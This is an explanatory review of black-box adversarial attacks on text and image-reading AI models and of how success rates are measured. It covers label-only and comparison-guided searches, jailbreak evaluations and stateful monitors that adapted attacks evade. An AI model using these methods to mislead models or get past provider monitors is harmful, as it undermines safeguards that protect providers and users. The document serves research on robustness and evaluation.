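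If the random start determines whether a label-only attack succeeds, the attack should still work with far fewer than 1,000 queries. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LBA* using short film reviews and BERT. Their attack, also called LBA, changes one word at random, then decides whether to query the model based on the new text's fluency, its similarity to the original, and which word positions have produced wrong answers so far. The table compares LBA with HQA-Attack and with TextFooler, which uses the model's output probabilities.

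| Queries allowed | TextFooler: success | Label-only: success | HQA-Attack: words changed | LBA: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.7% | 90.7% | 25.2% | 14.0% |
| 100 | 51.9% | 93.6% | 16.2% | 12.4% |
| 150 | 73.2% | 94.6% | 14.4% | 12.1% |

With 50 queries, label-only attacks succeed far more often than TextFooler. But TextFooler rejects texts whose meaning is too far from the original, while the label-only attacks' random start can replace most of a sentence at once. This may change the sentence's meaning, so many of their successes are doubtful. When Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label the texts from the 50-query attacks, it gave the original label to 66% of LBA's texts and 62% of HQA-Attack's, compared with 91.5% of the unchanged reviews.

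People had similar trouble recognizing the original label, with ten volunteers choosing it for 65% of the film reviews HQA-Attack altered using a budget of 100 queries. In the tests by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, which allowed 1,000 queries, the figure was 87%. The comparison is rough because different people judged different samples of 50 reviews, but it suggests that much of the benefit of extra queries is in preserving the text's meaning.

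These attacks can also mislead large language models. With 50 queries per review, the random start misled a GPT-4o model on 72% of the film reviews. LBA left about 20% of the words changed, while the other attacks left about a third changed. Against BERT, LBA left 14% changed.

### Replacing the score with a comparison

Label-only attacks must start from an input that already misleads the model. Zhang and colleagues instead start from an ordinary input and guide the search by asking the target model to compare two candidates. They tested this in October 2025, mainly on models that accept images as well as text.

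The search is a form of hill climbing. The attacker makes one random change to the current image, shows the model both versions and asks which is less likely to contain the object in the picture. If the model picks the new version, the search continues from there. Otherwise, the attacker discards the change and tries another. Occasionally, the attacker also has to ask the model the ordinary question about the current image alone, to check whether the image misleads it.

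It may seem surprising that one word can replace a probability. Let s(x) be the probability the target model gives to the right answer. Hill climbing accepts a new version if

s(x_new) < s(x)

This requires knowing only which of the two values is lower. If the probability falls from 0.97 to 0.95, the search proceeds the same way whether it receives both numbers or only the fact that the second is lower. Losing the numbers would hinder a greedy search that ranks many words by influence more, because it would need many comparisons to order them.

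The model could instead state its confidence as a number, and some attacks on text use such numbers. To check which signal is better, Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose internal scores they could read. They ran an attack guided by those scores and, at each step, asked the model how confident it was on a scale from 1 to 100. Nearly all its answers were 0, 5 or 95, so they would probably not have shown a fall from 0.97 to 0.95.

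The comparisons agreed with the internal scores much better. The model sometimes picked the worse image, but only when the two were nearly equal, so these mistakes did little harm to the search. More often it rejected a useful change, which wasted a query. This check covers one model, and Zhang and colleagues note that closed models accepted new versions more readily.

Independent evidence supports this. In *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025) had five models answer questions from 14 tasks and asked each model which of two questions it was more confident about. They used these comparisons to rank the questions by confidence, much as chess ratings rank players from game results. They then measured how accurate a model was if it could skip the questions it was least sure of. On this measure, comparisons scored an average of 3.5% higher than directly stated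 confidence.

That gain is modest, and it comes from comparing different questions, while the attack compares two nearly identical images. But the study supports the explanation that stated numbers are too coarse. Shrivastava and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 for half of all examples. They suggest that models see few training examples that teach them the difference between 85% and 90%, whereas a comparison gives them something to measure against.

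### Results on images

Zhang and colleagues used 57 photographs from the standard ImageNet collection that all ten target models had identified correctly. The attacker could change any pixel by up to an eighth of its full range and send 1,000 queries per image. An attack succeeded if the model denied that the object was in the picture.

The first of two main baselines, transfer, prepares the altered image on three freely available models and sends it to the target. The second runs the search with log probabilities on targets that return them. The table also shows results when the comparisons start from a transferred image.

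| Model | Comparisons | Transfer | Transfer, then comparisons | Log probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 5.3% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 21.0% | 68.4% | 71.9% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 47.4% | 75.5% | 77.2% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 26.3% | 57.9% | 71.9% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 28.1% | 63.2% | 70.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.8% | 92.9% | 94.7% | 87.7% |
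| GPT-5 mini | 35.1% | 71.9% | 80.7% | – |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 45.6% | 35.1% | 59.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 14.0% | 49.1% | 56.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.3% | 31.6% | 64.9% | – |

Used alone, the comparisons beat transfer only on Claude Haiku 3.5. They are more useful as a second stage after transfer. On Claude Opus 4, they raised the success rate of transferred images from 31.6% to 64.9%.

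Some of that gain may come from chance rather than the comparisons, since 1,000 attempts could produce some successes without any guidance, and the baselines don't include an unguided random search. The changes are also not always subtle. In one published example, the target model's output explained its choice by the purple square covering the middle of the fish. If an overlay really hides the object, "no fish" is a more reasonable answer.

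Zhang and colleagues also report that comparisons raised success rates in tests of safety refusals and of instructions hidden in documents.

#### Were more capable models easier to attack?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models were easier to mislead. The three Qwen models fit this claim well, with success rates of 5.3%, 21.0% and 47.4% as size increases, but the results for the two Llama models differ by only one image. The pattern doesn't hold in the other two families. Claude Haiku 3.5 was easier to mislead than the larger Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and GPT-4o mini was easier to mislead than the newer GPT-5 mini. With 57 images, a rate near 50% has a standard error of almost seven percentage points, so a small difference between two models is weak evidence that one is easier to mislead.

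The log-probability column suggests a narrower explanation for Qwen. When the search used log-probabilities, it misled the smallest model on 93.0% of images and the largest on 82.5%, so the smallest model wasn't robust. It guided the text-only search poorly because it always chose the first of the two images, even when the researchers swapped them.

A harder test, in which the attack had to make the model report a particular wrong object, gave similar evidence. Comparisons failed on all the Qwen and Llama models, which couldn't handle the more complicated question, although log probabilities worked. On GPT-5 mini, comparisons raised the success rate from 70.1% to 79.0%. The attack apparently works only if the model can make comparisons well enough. The results don't show that capability beyond that level makes a model more vulnerable, and all ten models are now old.

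### Withholding probabilities

Across the six models that return log probabilities, the average success rate was 69% when the search used log probabilities and 30% when it used comparisons. When both searches started from transferred images, the averages were 92% and 75%. Withholding log probabilities therefore makes attacks harder, but much less so when the attacker can prepare a good starting point.

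According to *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024), OpenAI restricted this information in September 2023 and again in March 2024, which made attacks more expensive but not impossible. The second restriction followed the disclosure of a different kind of attack, described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024).

When a provider withholds log probabilities, outside testers lose a useful way to detect unannounced changes to a model. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send a one-letter prompt, request a single token and test whether the average log probabilities have shifted. This can reveal a change as small as one step of further training. Hourly checks of one endpoint would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two methods that use only the text. Detecting these changes also matters for robustness research, because a published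 success rate may no longer apply after the model is updated.

Researchers can also measure less when a model doesn't return probabilities. Štorek and colleagues, for example, had to use an unguided search for Claude. Some products, such as Jev, can't withhold probabilities because their answers are probabilities.

Withholding numbers does nothing against the comparison attack, because the attacker gets the signal from the model's words. Zhang and colleagues suggest training models to refuse comparisons that could guide an attack, or restricting what they say about their confidence on sensitive questions. Both would be awkward in practice, because people often ask a model which of two pictures or drafts is better, and it's useful to know when a model is unsure.

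### Query limits and account bans

Limiting queries weakens some searches much more than others. In the film-review test, cutting the budget from 150 queries to 50 reduced TextFooler's success from 73% to 14%, while the label-only attacks lost only four percentage points but produced worse texts. *TextHacker* (2022) similarly found that genetic and particle swarm searches did much worse than label-only attacks with fewer than 2,000 queries.

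Cost limits these searches less than it used to. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) estimated that one adversarial input cost $0.50 to $1, assuming 1,000 queries to a commercial service. In 2026, a universal search on Jev used 50,000 queries and cost about $3. A limit of 50 queries might stop that search, but it would also block legitimate uses, such as a company sorting a morning's email.

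Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried HQA-Attack on text classifiers from Google and Alibaba, but the services' limited budgets restricted them to 100 reviews and 350 queries per method.

Providers can also ban accounts. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, treat a ban as a cost to the attacker. If each new account requires a payment or a phone number, the number of accounts an attacker loses before succeeding measures how well the defence works. But a provider has to recognise an attack before it can ban anyone. This is fairly easy when prompts ask for something forbidden, but harder when the attacker only replaces a few words in a film review with synonyms.

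The clearest evidence that bans have an effect is that the risk of one kept researchers from testing RL-ATTACK on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini Pro. As a result, the public knows less about how these models respond to the attack.

### Detecting similar queries

A search sends many inputs that differ only slightly, and a provider can look for this pattern. Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed this for image classifiers. Their system stores a compressed version of each image an account sends, measures the average distance from each new image to its nearest neighbours in that history, and reports an attack if the distance is too small. The researchers set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

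*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to all accounts at once, using short fingerprints that are almost the same for similar images. It detected most attacks within two to six queries. When it rejected every query it flagged, the attacks' success rate fell to 0%.

These results don't carry over easily to text. Unrelated photographs are rarely almost identical, but thousands of customers may ask a chatbot for the same thing, and a company's software may send the same instructions with every document. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) warns that even for earlier detectors, comparing queries in pairs can flag harmless ones that are similar. More recent work therefore also looks for other signs. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), for example, uses patterns in how the model's results change over a series of queries.

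In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) tested a detector for language models that groups queries with similar meanings. Once a group has five queries, a second model reads a sample of them and judges whether the group as a whole is harmful. If so, the system blocks every later query that falls into the group.

The researchers ran two existing searches that try to get forbidden requests past a safety filter. The searches succeeded on 77% and 80% of the requests with the filter alone, but adding grouping reduced these rates to 0% and 9%. However, attacks adapted to the defence still succeeded.

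Grouping also blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, compared with 0.35% for the filter alone. These queries came from public chat collections, so the rate on a real service may differ. Sabolić and colleagues think a better prompt for the second model might lower the 3.5% rate.

It's less clear that grouping would stop the attacks on reviews, code and documents described earlier. The second model looks for harmful content, and a group of restaurant reviews that differ by a few synonyms doesn't contain any. A provider could block such groups for their similarity alone, but a developer trying several wordings of a prompt or a researcher measuring the model's robustness would produce the same pattern.

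Checking every query against earlier ones could also slow a service down. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor to detect harmful tasks split across several accounts. It added a negligible delay for about 99% of traffic and caught these attacks about 30% earlier than a monitor that checks one conversation at a time. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. Such monitoring also requires storing users' queries. Chen, Carlini and Wagner note that keeping queries longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, which is one reason they store compressed versions.

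A monitor's position also affects which searches it can detect. An application built on Jev can't detect the search for a universal text, but TypeSafe receives all the queries and could look for the pattern. No monitor at the target can detect a search run entirely on another model. The transferred images in the table misled the ten models between 32% and 93% of the time without any search on the target. Chen, Carlini and Wagner recommend combining query detection with a classifier trained to resist transferred inputs.

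## How attack success rates are counted and compared

Researchers usually compare success rates to decide whether one search beats another or whether a defence weakens an attack. A success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of inputs attacked, but researchers count both in different ways. A single counting choice can change a rate by more than the difference between the rates of the two attacks being compared.

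### Small samples

XOXO made Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 write insecure code on 40% of the CWEval-Python functions it attacked, and GPT 4.1 on 50%, but both rates come from very few functions. According to Peng and colleagues, CWEval has 119 tasks in five languages, or about 24 per language. The Python part seems to have 25, because the share each of the eight models solved before the attack is always a multiple of 4%. Claude solved 40% of them and GPT 4.1 solved 48%, so XOXO attacked 10 and 12 functions and succeeded on 4 and 6.

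A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a result. The true rate here is the one the attack would reach on a very large number of similar functions. Suppose it were 10% for Claude. Four or more successes in ten attacks would then occur only about 1.3% of the time, so 10% is probably too low. The Clopper-Pearson interval applies this reasoning in both directions. For k successes in n attacks, its 95% limits are the rates at which

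P(k or more successes, if the true rate is the lower limit) = 0.025

P(k or fewer successes, if the true rate is the upper limit) = 0.025

The confidence interval runs from 12% to 74% for 4 successes out of 10, and from 21% to 79% for 6 out of 12. These intervals overlap almost completely, so the results give no reason to think that either model is easier to attack. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 40% and 50%, a researcher would need nearly 400 attackable functions per model. HumanEval+ comes closer to that sample size. GPT 4.1 solved 132 of its problems, and the attack broke 108 of those solutions, or 82%, with an interval of about 74% to 88%.

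Running the same attack again doesn't add new functions. Štorek and colleagues attacked the open models five times each. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B had 13 attackable functions, so the five runs made 65 attacks, but a function that resists one run will often resist the next. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, recommends a standard correction for this:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

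m is the number of attacks per function and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ were 0.75, the 65 attacks would be equivalent to about 16 independent ones.

A measured success rate of zero also has an interval. If 520 independent attacks all fail, the highest plausible success rate is the one at which all 520 would fail 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^520 = 0.05 for that rate, p, gives 0.57%, or about one success in 174 attacks. Dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives a quick approximation.

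The sampled functions also differ between models, because an attack usually covers only those the model first got right. A weak model may have solved only the easy functions, while a strong one also solved some with less confidence. One remedy is to use only inputs that every model got right, as in the test with 57 photographs.

Using the same inputs is especially helpful when comparing two attacks. Suppose attack A succeeds on 60 of 100 inputs and attack B on 50 of the same 100. If A alone succeeded on 12 and B alone on 2, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 1.3% of the time. If the numbers were 20 and 10, the figure would be about 10%. The success rates are the same in both cases, so a paper that reports only the rates omits the best evidence about whether the attacks differ.

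### Repeated tries

At temperatures above 0, a model's answers are partly random, so it can get an unchanged input wrong on some tries and right on others. Let p be the chance of a wrong answer on one try. The chance of a right answer is 1 − p, and the chance of n right answers in a row is (1 − p)^n if the tries are independent. The chance of at least one wrong answer is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

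If each useless change to an input has an independent 5% chance of producing a wrong answer, 70 such changes have a 97% chance of producing at least one. An attack that tried up to 70 useless changes on each input and stopped at the first wrong answer would seem almost perfect.

The figure of 70 queries comes from a real experiment. At temperature 0, GCGS misled Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B on 50.63% of HumanEval+ problems, with an average of 492 queries. At temperature 1, its success rate rose to 99.56% and the average fell to 70 queries. Štorek and colleagues concluded that higher temperatures make models more vulnerable to the attack. But if the model got each unchanged problem wrong once in 70 tries, repeating the problem until the model failed would also take 70 queries on average. They don't report testing this, so it isn't clear how much the renamings contributed.

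The problem doesn't completely disappear at temperature 0. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found in *The Great Pretender* that some models' output still varied at this setting. Štorek and colleagues note that Anthropic doesn't guarantee identical answers. Their attacks on Claude averaged 4,690 queries per CWEval function. An unchanged prompt that produced insecure code once in 5,000 tries on average would have a 61% chance of doing so at least once in 4,690 tries.

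A researcher can measure this effect by sending the original input as many times as the attack sends changed ones. An unguided search is a second control, which shows how often random changes work without a score to guide them. In a made-up example with equal query budgets, resampling produces errors on 30 of 100 problems, unguided search on 70 and guided search on 78. Of the 78 successes, resampling alone accounts for 30, the changes for another 40 and the guidance for eight.

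Sending the same request repeatedly can produce a high attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) examined jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to answer requests it should refuse. They sent unchanged requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier study tested 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, with about 50 tries each. The best method reached 88%, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the rates aren't exactly comparable, but most of the methods probably did no better than repeating the request.

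Chouldechova and colleagues also describe a published comparison in which one method succeeded on 89% of requests and GCG on 31%. The first method could choose the best of 392 replies to each request, while GCG got one. If each reply had only a 1% chance of success, 392 replies would include at least one success 98% of the time.

#### When some inputs are harder than others

The formula gives the success rate for a set of inputs only if p is the same for all of them. Suppose half the inputs never fail and the other half fail on 10% of tries. The average is still 5%, as in the first example, but 70 tries now produce errors on only 50% of the inputs instead of 97%, because the rest never fail.

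Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the differences between inputs with a Beta distribution. This is a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, and its shape depends on two numbers, α and β. When α is small, many inputs have a p very close to 0. For a large number of tries N, the success rate is approximately

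1 − c · N^(−α), where c = Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. The table compares two sets of inputs with the same average p of 9.1%. The last column uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, values from one of the paper's simulations.

| Tries per input | Success if every input has the same p | Success if p varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
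| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 89% |

With α = 0.4, ten times as many tries cut the share of inputs that still resist by a factor of about 2.5.

Attacks differ in α, so their ranking can depend on the number of tries. Feng and colleagues compared two jailbreaks on GPT-4.1-mini. The one that makes random changes to the text of a request had a lower success rate than the other on the first try but a higher one by the fifteenth. To avoid sending thousands of queries, they also used 100 tries per request to predict the success rate at 1,000. Their predictions were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

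A victim may ask the model only once, so how often a finished attack works also matters. Searches tend to overestimate this rate because they stop at the first success, which may have been due to chance. The solution is to test the finished input again with new queries, as the researchers did with FlipJev's texts.

### Queries that the average leaves out

An attack can also look cheap because the researchers don't count the preparation. GCGS's average of 46 queries per attack on the CodeT5+ defect classifier, for example, leaves out the warm-up. Spreading the warm-up queries over the attacks that follow gives

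total queries per attack = 46 + 1,662,134 ÷ number of attacks

Including the warm-up, an attacker with 1,000 programs would use an average of about 1,708 queries per program, far more than the 177 that GCGS needed without a warm-up. With 100,000 programs, the average would fall to about 63.

RL-ATTACK's average query counts also exclude the queries made during training. Once trained, the attacker averaged 26 to 29 queries per prompt against GPT-5.4-mini on questions the model should refuse. Chen and colleagues trained one attacker with a single pass through 16,776 prompts, making at least one query for each. They tried 99 training configurations, which would have taken at least 1.66 million queries in total if each used all the prompts.

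Chen and colleagues left the training queries out of their count because they went to Llama Guard 4, a cheap safety classifier, and not to the target model, GPT-5.4-mini. The target's provider couldn't have detected or limited these queries, but the attacker still had to pay for them. It would be clearest to give separate totals for queries to the target during the attack, queries to the target beforehand and queries to other models.

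Average query counts can also differ in whether they include failed attacks. Suppose an attack succeeds on 50 of 100 inputs after 20 queries each and reaches its limit of 1,000 queries on the other 50. The average is 20 queries over the successful attacks but 510 over all attacks. The total is 51,000 queries, or 1,020 for each success. Yoo and colleagues counted only successful attacks in their comparison of word-substitution searches, while Štorek and colleagues averaged over all attacks, so their query counts can't be compared directly.

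### Successes that aren't errors

An attack that makes a model give a wrong label succeeds only if the original answer is still right for the changed input. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), an early and influential test of this, asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that an attack's changes preserved a text's meaning. It required an average of 4 ("agree"), but TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and those of Alzantot and colleagues' genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. In one film review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling".

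The researchers then kept TextFooler's search but required the changed words and sentences to be more similar to the originals and added a grammar check. The attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Since the search was the same, the drop came entirely from the stricter limits on permitted changes. The choice of permitted changes also had a large effect in the benchmark of search methods.

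*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) recommends estimating a "real" success rate, which counts only changed texts that people consider equivalent to the original. Suppose an attack has a success rate of 80%, and people accept 30 of the 50 successful texts they check. The estimate is then

80% × 30/50 = 48%

The sample of 50 adds uncertainty. The Clopper-Pearson interval for 30 out of 50 is 45% to 74%, so the real success rate could plausibly be from 36% to 59%, even if the 80% were exact. Using language models for this check, as Lan and colleagues did for attacks on Jev, makes larger samples practical.

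An automatic similarity score is a poor way to check whether a changed prompt keeps its original meaning. In RL-ATTACK's tests on text-generating models, the average similarity between original and changed prompts was 0.96 to 0.99. For PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request, it was 0.44 to 0.60. High scores are expected for RL-ATTACK because it changed only 1% to 5% of the tokens, but changing a single word can still reverse the meaning of a sentence. PAIR's low scores don't prove that its requests had a different aim. Both attacks should be judged mainly by whether the reply does what the original request asked for.

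Attack success rates can mislead when the original requests aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read 160 supposedly harmful requests that other researchers had used to test jailbreaks. Some asked for ordinary information, such as how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of ten requests about political activities, they found only one that a model would clearly break OpenAI's rules by answering, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Models had answered 31% to 52% of the 160 requests without any attack, which may reflect the choice of requests more than the models' safety.

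### Judges that disagree

When a model writes text, a judge has to decide whether the attack worked. Chen and colleagues used two judges to compare RL-ATTACK with PAIR on GPT-5.4-mini. The table converts their post-attack accuracies into success rates.

| Judge | PAIR | RL-ATTACK |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 3.0% | 16.0% |

PAIR was three times as successful as RL-ATTACK when judged by Llama Guard, which labeled 77.6% of the replies to PAIR's requests safe. The moderation service labeled 97.0% of the same replies safe, and by its labels RL-ATTACK was much more successful than PAIR.

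But the two judges rated different replies. Each attack continues until its judge reports a success or the budget runs out, so changing the judge changes the final prompts. The table therefore reflects both the judges' disagreement about what is harmful and differences between the runs.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, separated these effects by giving eight judges the same replies from two older models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. One of the researchers also labeled by hand the 1,040 replies to GCG attacks. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 replies that the researcher had labeled as successes.

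The researcher's labels showed little difference between the models, with success rates of 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark gave 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 3 look safer. OpenAI's moderation service gave 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes it look more dangerous. The published counts show how the moderation service arrived at its result:

| Out of 520 replies per model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
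|---|---|---|
| Successes according to the researcher | 22 | 26 |
| Successes that the service flagged | 7 | 6 |
| Other replies that it flagged | 11 | 34 |
| Success rate according to the service | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The service found about the same number of real successes for both models. It produced three times as many false alarms on Llama 3, mainly by flagging refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons.

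Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for this kind of error:

reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it counts as successes. For Llama 3, the TPR was 6/26 (23%) and the FPR was 34/494 (6.9%). The formula then gives 0.23 × 5.0% + 0.069 × 95.0%, or about 7.7%. Most of this comes from the second term, because real successes were so rare that the 34 misjudged failures outnumbered all 26 of them.

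Researchers can label a sample by hand to estimate the judge's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR), then solve the formula for the true attack success rate. They need to do this separately for each model and each attack, because a judge's error rates can vary with the kind of reply. The estimate becomes very unstable if TPR and FPR are close.

Some disagreements between judges come from different definitions of harm rather than from errors. When a model answers a request for fake news with an obvious joke, a judge that checks only for refusals counts the attack as a success, while one that checks whether the text could mislead anyone does not. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Wan and colleagues' own labels come from one person, so they treat the labels as a reference point rather than as the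 truth.

Large differences in success rate are safer to rely on. Wan and colleagues also tested an attack that edits the model to remove its tendency to refuse. All eight judges gave this attack a success rate at least 58 percentage points higher than GCG's.

#### Cutoffs and chance

A judge that gives a score also needs a cutoff. Wan and colleagues had one judge rate replies from 1 to 5. Counting every score of 3 or more as a success gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

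If the judge is itself a language model with a temperature above 0, its verdict on the same reply can change. Monteuuis and colleagues describe ten replies, seven clearly harmful and three borderline, with a 50% chance that the judge calls each borderline reply harmful. The success rate for the same ten replies can then range from 70% to 100%.

Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. PAIR's rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. With the judge's temperature at 0, the stricter rule made no difference. The test used small sets of prompts, including one with only ten, so the exact figures are uncertain.

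Requiring ten successes in a row is much stricter than requiring one success in ten tries. If a borderline reply is judged harmful half the time, the chance of at least one harmful verdict in ten is 99.9%, but the chance of ten harmful verdicts is only 0.1%. A paper that doesn't explain its rule could be using either one.

#### Judging code

Tests make code easier to judge, but attack success rates still depend on how the code is checked. Peng and colleagues criticise earlier security benchmarks for relying on scanners that look for known patterns. In one of their examples, a scanner's rule caught two insecure ways of checking a web address but missed two slightly different ones, and it also flagged a secure version. CWEval runs the code instead. Each task has a secure solution that passes all the tests and an insecure one that fails only the security tests, to confirm that the tests can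 tell them apart. NameTrap's success rates depend on two scanners, so they measure something different from XOXO's results on CWEval.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of a probability, much as the survival rate in a medical trial estimates future patients' chance of survival. To define that probability, researchers have to specify what counts as success, which inputs the attack is meant for, what resources the attacker has, and how to combine several tries on one input.

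Two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. Comparing 392 replies with one reply fails this condition, as would comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must estimate its probability well. Unsuitable inputs can break this condition, as can a judge that makes more errors on one model than on the other.

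The comparison of GCGS with RNNS on the CodeBERT clone detector largely meets both conditions for claiming that GCGS is the stronger attack on this task. It is weaker evidence that GCGS has the better search method. NameTrap's lead over XOXO supports only a claim about attackers limited to 200 queries.

#### What a failed attack proves

People also use low success rates as evidence that a model is safe. Kaur calculates how strong this evidence is by comparing two possibilities, a higher failure rate p₁ and a lower, acceptable one p₀. If n independent tests find no failures, the odds in favour of the higher rate change by a factor of

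((1 − p₁) ÷ (1 − p₀))^n

With 520 tests, p₁ = 1% and p₀ = 0.5%, the factor is about 0.07, so a perfect result makes the odds that the model has the higher rate roughly 14 times smaller. With p₁ = 0.1% and p₀ = 0.05%, the factor is 0.77, and the same result barely changes the odds. A benchmark of this size can therefore provide useful evidence about common failures but little about rare ones.

The calculation also covers searches that adapt to the model's replies, but each search counts as one test because its queries aren't independent. If an attacker sends 100 queries and uses each reply to choose the next, that is one test. By this standard, a GCGS search that sends thousands of queries about one function provides one result.

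For an adaptive attack, p₁ and p₀ become the chances that the attack succeeds on a vulnerable model and on an acceptable one. If they are 90% and 10%, one failed attack divides the odds that the model is vulnerable by nine. If they are 90% and 85%, one failure reduces the odds by only a third. Both attacks have a 90% success rate on vulnerable models, so that figure alone doesn't show how informative a failure is. Kaur recommends trying the attack on a model known to have the weakness and also estimating how often it succeeds on acceptable models.

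Attack success rates apply only to inputs like the ones tested. Kaur found that the prompts in two common jailbreak benchmarks resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled ordinary users' queries. That may be reasonable for a benchmark of attacks, but a good result on it doesn't establish an upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use.

### What a report should state

Chouldechova et al. and Wan et al. ask researchers to define success and check their judge against that definition. Wan et al. also ask them to report the judge's version, instructions and cutoff, and to use more than one judge for comparisons where possible. Kaur asks for exact counts, not just percentages, as well as the unit of counting and any dependence between tests.

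The table lists these recommendations along with the controls and query counts discussed above, with each item filled in for XOXO's attack on GPT 4.1 using CWEval-Python.

| What to state | XOXO against GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|
| Target model and settings | the version of April 14, 2025, at temperature 0 |
| Inputs attacked | 12 functions that the model had first solved, apparently out of 25 |
| Permitted changes | consistent renaming in the three solved problems included in the prompt |
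| Check that the right answer is the same | the renamed code behaves as before, and the request is unchanged |
| Test of success | the new code passes every functional test but fails at least one security test |
| Successes and 95% interval | 6 of 12, or 50% (21% to 79%) |
| Queries during the attack | 4,144 on average, including failed attacks |
| Queries beforehand | none for a warm-up |
| Unguided search with the same budget | not run, because of the cost |
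| Resampling of the unchanged prompt | none reported |
| Repeat runs | one full run on this benchmark |

Comparing two attacks requires the same information about each. Researchers should also publish the individual queries, replies and verdicts where this is safe. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing records weren't detailed enough to recalculate the published rates.
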